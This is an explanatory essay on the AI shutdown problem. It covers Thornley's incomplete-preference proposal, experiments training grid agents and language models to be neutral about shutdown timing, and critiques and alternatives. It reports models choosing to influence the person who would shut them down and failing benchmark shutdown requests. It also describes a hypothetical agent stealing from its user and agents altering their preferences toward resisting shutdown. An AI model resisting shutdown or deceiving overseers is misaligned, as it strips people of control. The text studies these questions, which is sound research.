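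Thornley argues that choosing at random between different lengths wouldn't make such an agent resist shutdown half the time, because an agent in the real world never simply chooses a length. Whatever it does, it could shut down early or late, and its actions only change the probabilities. The argument then relies on the principle that an agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, if an ice cream shop picks a customer's flavour by spinning a wheel, a customer with no preference between the flavours won't pay a dollar to bias the spin.

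Suppose resisting shutdown costs an agent one paperclip but makes a late shutdown much more likely:

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips will resist shutdown. A POST-agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each trajectory length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at both lengths, and it ignores the higher chance of a late shutdown that comes with resisting, so it allows shutdown. For the same reason, it won't give up paperclips to bring shutdown forward. Thornley calls this property neutrality.

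Neutral agents can still make long-term investments. Under some further assumptions, Thornley derives a rule for how they choose:

score of an action = sum over possible lengths of (expected utility given that length)

Suppose one action earns $1 today and nothing tomorrow, while another earns nothing today and $3 tomorrow. If the agent might shut down after either day, the first action scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second. Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain they can't change their chance of dying at any given moment. That person would still plan for the future but wouldn't try to live longer.

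The argument applies only when resisting shutdown would leave the agent worse off for at least one possible shutdown time and better off for none. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true, because the agent could have put the same effort into its goals. But an agent might block its shutdown button without giving anything up, if the most convenient place to build a factory happened to cover the button. An agent might also treat successful resistance as evidence of its own power, and so expect to make ten paperclips on the second day after resisting. Resisting would then look better if shutdown came late, and neutrality would no longer rule it out. Thornley expects agents in such cases to put very little effort into resisting, and so to fail, but this is a prediction about how future agents will reason.

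### Rewarding a mix of lengths

To train POST-agents, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, use a reward that shrinks when an agent repeats a length it has already chosen. The agent plays the same small game many times, collecting coins on a grid. Pressing a button on the grid delays shutdown. The reward for collecting a coin is:

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (c/m)

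Here c is the coin's value, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a history of the length it chose. The symbol i is the number of the current round, k is the number of available lengths, and a is the number of earlier rounds with the length the agent has now chosen. The constant λ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one in the first two rounds. In the third round, collecting the maximum earns 0.9^(2 − 1) = 0.9 if the agent chooses the short length again and 0.9^(0 − 1) ≈ 1.11 if it chooses the long one. Alternating would earn the most, but the agent can't remember earlier rounds, so its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as it can. Thornley and colleagues proved that every optimal policy for this reward does this, provided there is more than one round.

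They measure how evenly an agent chooses between lengths with a formula from information theory:

neutrality = −sum over lengths of (probability of length × log₂ probability of length)

With two lengths, an even split scores 1 bit. A 90/10 split scores 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. A second measure, usefulness, is the average share of coins the agent collects out of those available at the length it chose.

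In the first experiments, very simple agents learned to be both useful and neutral. They needed only a few more rounds than agents trained on an ordinary reward to become good at collecting coins. But these experiments did not test whether an agent would behave the same way on a new grid.

### Results on new grids and language models

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids. They then tested the networks on 200 other grids with new designs.

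| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness, training grids | Usefulness, new grids | Neutrality, new grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, discounted reward | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, discounted reward | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.769 |

A neutrality of 0.75 means choosing one length about 79% of the time. The agents trained with the discounted reward were also more useful on new grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept these agents from memorising the training grids.

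They also trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on written descriptions of such games. In a separate test, the model could influence the person who would shut it down. In one example, leaving the person alone gave a 90% chance of an early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10% chance of a late one with 46. Influencing the person gave a 25% chance of an early shutdown with 8 coins and a 75% chance of a late one with 30. Influencing the person raises the expected total from 23.5 coins to 24.5, but yields fewer coins whether the shutdown is early or late. A model trained on an ordinary reward chose influence 91% of the time, and the model trained on the discounted reward did so 47% of the time. This is weak evidence of neutrality, because a model that had learned to choose at random would choose influence about 50% of the time.

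A newer version of the paper, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports a better test on two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The training prompts offered a better and a worse option for each history length, short and long. On new kinds of task, Qwen's probability of choosing a long history fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and Llama's from 78.9% to 50.2%. Both models almost always avoided the worse options.

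The models then answered 500 questions in which influencing shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at every length.

| Measure | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Questions where influence was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

Both models ended well below 50%, so random choice can't explain these results. The training prompts involved only guaranteed outcomes, so the results support Thornley's prediction that gaps between histories will make an agent neutral about gambles. But a fully neutral agent would never choose influence here, and these models would still choose it more than a fifth of the time if they sampled their answers according to their probabilities.

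Further tests suggest that training made Llama reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its score at every length. Qwen instead favoured influence in those cases, as a neutral agent should. All these tests used multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how a trained agent would respond to a shutdown request during a long task.

### Whether gaps make an agent exploitable

An agent with incomplete preferences may be open to a money pump. Suppose the ice cream customer has mint with chocolate chips. A trader offers pistachio in exchange, and the customer may accept because they have no preference between the two. The trader then offers plain mint for the pistachio, and the customer may accept again, ending up with a flavor they like less than the one they started with. If a capable agent noticed this danger, it might complete its own preferences and begin to care when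 it shuts down.

Thornley replies that an agent can make a plan and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. For example, the customer could refuse any flavour that is worse than one they have already given up. After trading mint with chips for pistachio, they would keep the pistachio and lose nothing. Thornley had argued in a 2023 essay, *There are no coherence theorems*, that avoiding exploitation does not require complete preferences.

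Gustafsson, whose money pumps for completeness Thornley cites, rejects resolute choice as irrational because it makes preferences depend on the past. For example, a customer who arrived with pistachio might swap it for plain mint, while one who had given up mint with chips to get the same pistachio would refuse. Thornley answers that a developer needs to know only whether an agent can follow such a rule, not whether philosophers would call it rational. This is a good answer to the claim that money pumps force agents to have complete preferences. But developers would still have to train agents to choose resolutely, and the shutdown experiments did not test this.

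The problem may seldom arise for completeness anyway. If every real action leaves some chance of every length, Thornley's scoring rule ranks all the agent's options, so its preferences are complete in practice. The same rule, however, violates the independence axiom. Consider these gambles, where the numbers are dollars earned:

- X: an 80% chance of a short history with 1, and a 20% chance of a long one with 6
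- Y: a 20% chance of a short history with 1, and an 80% chance of a long one with 5
- Z: a long history with 1, for certain

The agent prefers X to Y because X is better if the history is long and the two are equal if it is short. But if each gamble is replaced with a coin toss between it and Z, the agent prefers the toss that includes Y. Given a long history, the toss between Y and Z averages 2.78 and the toss between X and Z averages 1.83, because Y makes the good long history more likely relative to Z.

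Thornley acknowledges that money pumps exploiting violations of the independence axiom could push an agent to change its preferences, possibly towards resisting shutdown. He replies that changing its preferences would probably be difficult for the agent and take a lot of resources. A neutral agent also wouldn't spend extra resources to hide the attempt from people who might shut it down.

### What neutrality costs the user

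*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) compares a neutral agent to a person who reasons badly about taxes. The person decides not to pay because they would be richer without having paid, whether or not they go to jail. They ignore that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent similarly ignores how its actions affect when it is shut down.

Thornley had already answered a similar objection. The tax-dodger makes a mistake because they would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. A POST-agent has no preference between a long history and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

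The user may still lose out. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn $1 for its user by honest work or $2 by theft, and it earns another $100 if it is still running at the next step. The chance of shutdown before then is 99% if it steals and 1% if it works. The user can expect $100 from work and $3 from theft, but the agent steals, because theft earns a dollar more whether the agent is shut down or keeps running. Thornley accepts this drawback and points out that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid illegal acts. That works only if they notice the theft and the damage is not too severe.

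Thorstad also objects that neutral agents perform worse when running for longer would help. If a short run offers 2 coins and a long run offers 4, a perfectly neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 3 coins, when it could always collect 4. If the long run offers 1,000, the agent averages 501. It gets the maximum usefulness score in both cases, because the score compares the coins it collected only with the most it could have collected in a run of the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from ordinary usefulness.

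Some of this loss is intended, since the aim is to let people decide when shutdown happens. Thornley limits the loss by defining shutdown as receiving a particular signal. A rubbish-collecting robot can then wait for a gap in traffic, because a collision would damage it without counting as shutdown.

#### Whether the cost is necessary

Thorstad doubts that resistance to shutdown is likely enough to justify accepting this drawback. Thornley's theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat something disgusting it has found, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent may learn from a shutdown request that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about human wishes has a further reason to comply.

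This argument has less force against an agent that cares only about paperclips, which is the kind of agent Thornley's proposal guards against. The agent may learn from the request that people foresee harm, but it doesn't care about the harm. Thorstad replies that someone still has to show that training is likely to produce an agent so indifferent to people. The dispute is therefore largely about how badly alignment might fail, which the shutdown theorem doesn't address.

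Current models usually comply with shutdown requests. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted such requests into recorded tasks and gave seven models a way to check that they were genuine. The models failed to comply 0.8% to 3.6% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate on any one set, at 11.7%. In some responses the model put finishing the task first, and in others it called the request suspicious. Incomplete preferences might help with the first problem but would not teach a model to recognise a genuine request.

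### Giving up continuity, or a single probability

Other designs omit different axioms. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose giving shutdown instructions strict priority over everything else. The agent first compares actions by how well they obey the instruction, and considers its task only to break ties. This violates continuity, which would require the agent to accept some small risk of disobedience in return for a better result on its task. But strict priority, taken literally, would make an agent sacrifice any amount of useful work to reduce the risk of disobedience by one in a billion.

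Benavoli and colleagues also want AI systems to allow for incomplete preferences in people. If someone has to choose between two answers they can't compare, they may choose differently the next time. A system that assumes complete preferences will treat the change as irrational, which can weaken its reason to defer to that person.

Ambiguity aversion, or caution about unknown probabilities, is a smaller departure from the standard axioms. In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Adding yellow to both bets reverses their preference, which violates a version of the independence axiom.

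One rule that produces these choices is to value each bet by its worst possible odds. For a $100 prize, the values are:

| Bet | Possible chance of winning | Value at the worst odds |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $67 |

A developer might want similar caution from a system that compares a drug with known risks to one with unknown risks. But a Dutch-book penalty could train that caution away. The agent would pay nothing for a bet on black and up to $33 for a bet on "not black" (red or yellow). If the developer treats these prices as probabilities, they add up to only 1/3 instead of the required 1, which is a large violation.

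But if this agent sets separate prices for buying and selling, nobody can make a certain profit from it. By the same cautious rule, it would sell the bet on black for at least $67 and the bet on "not black" for at least $100. A bettor who bought both from the agent would pay $167 to win $100, and one who sold both to it would collect $33 and pay out $100. The agent incurs the penalty only because the penalty requires one price for both buying and selling. The designer chooses whether to impose that requirement, and also whether to require complete preferences about when the agent shuts down. An agent can avoid certain losses without meeting either requirement.
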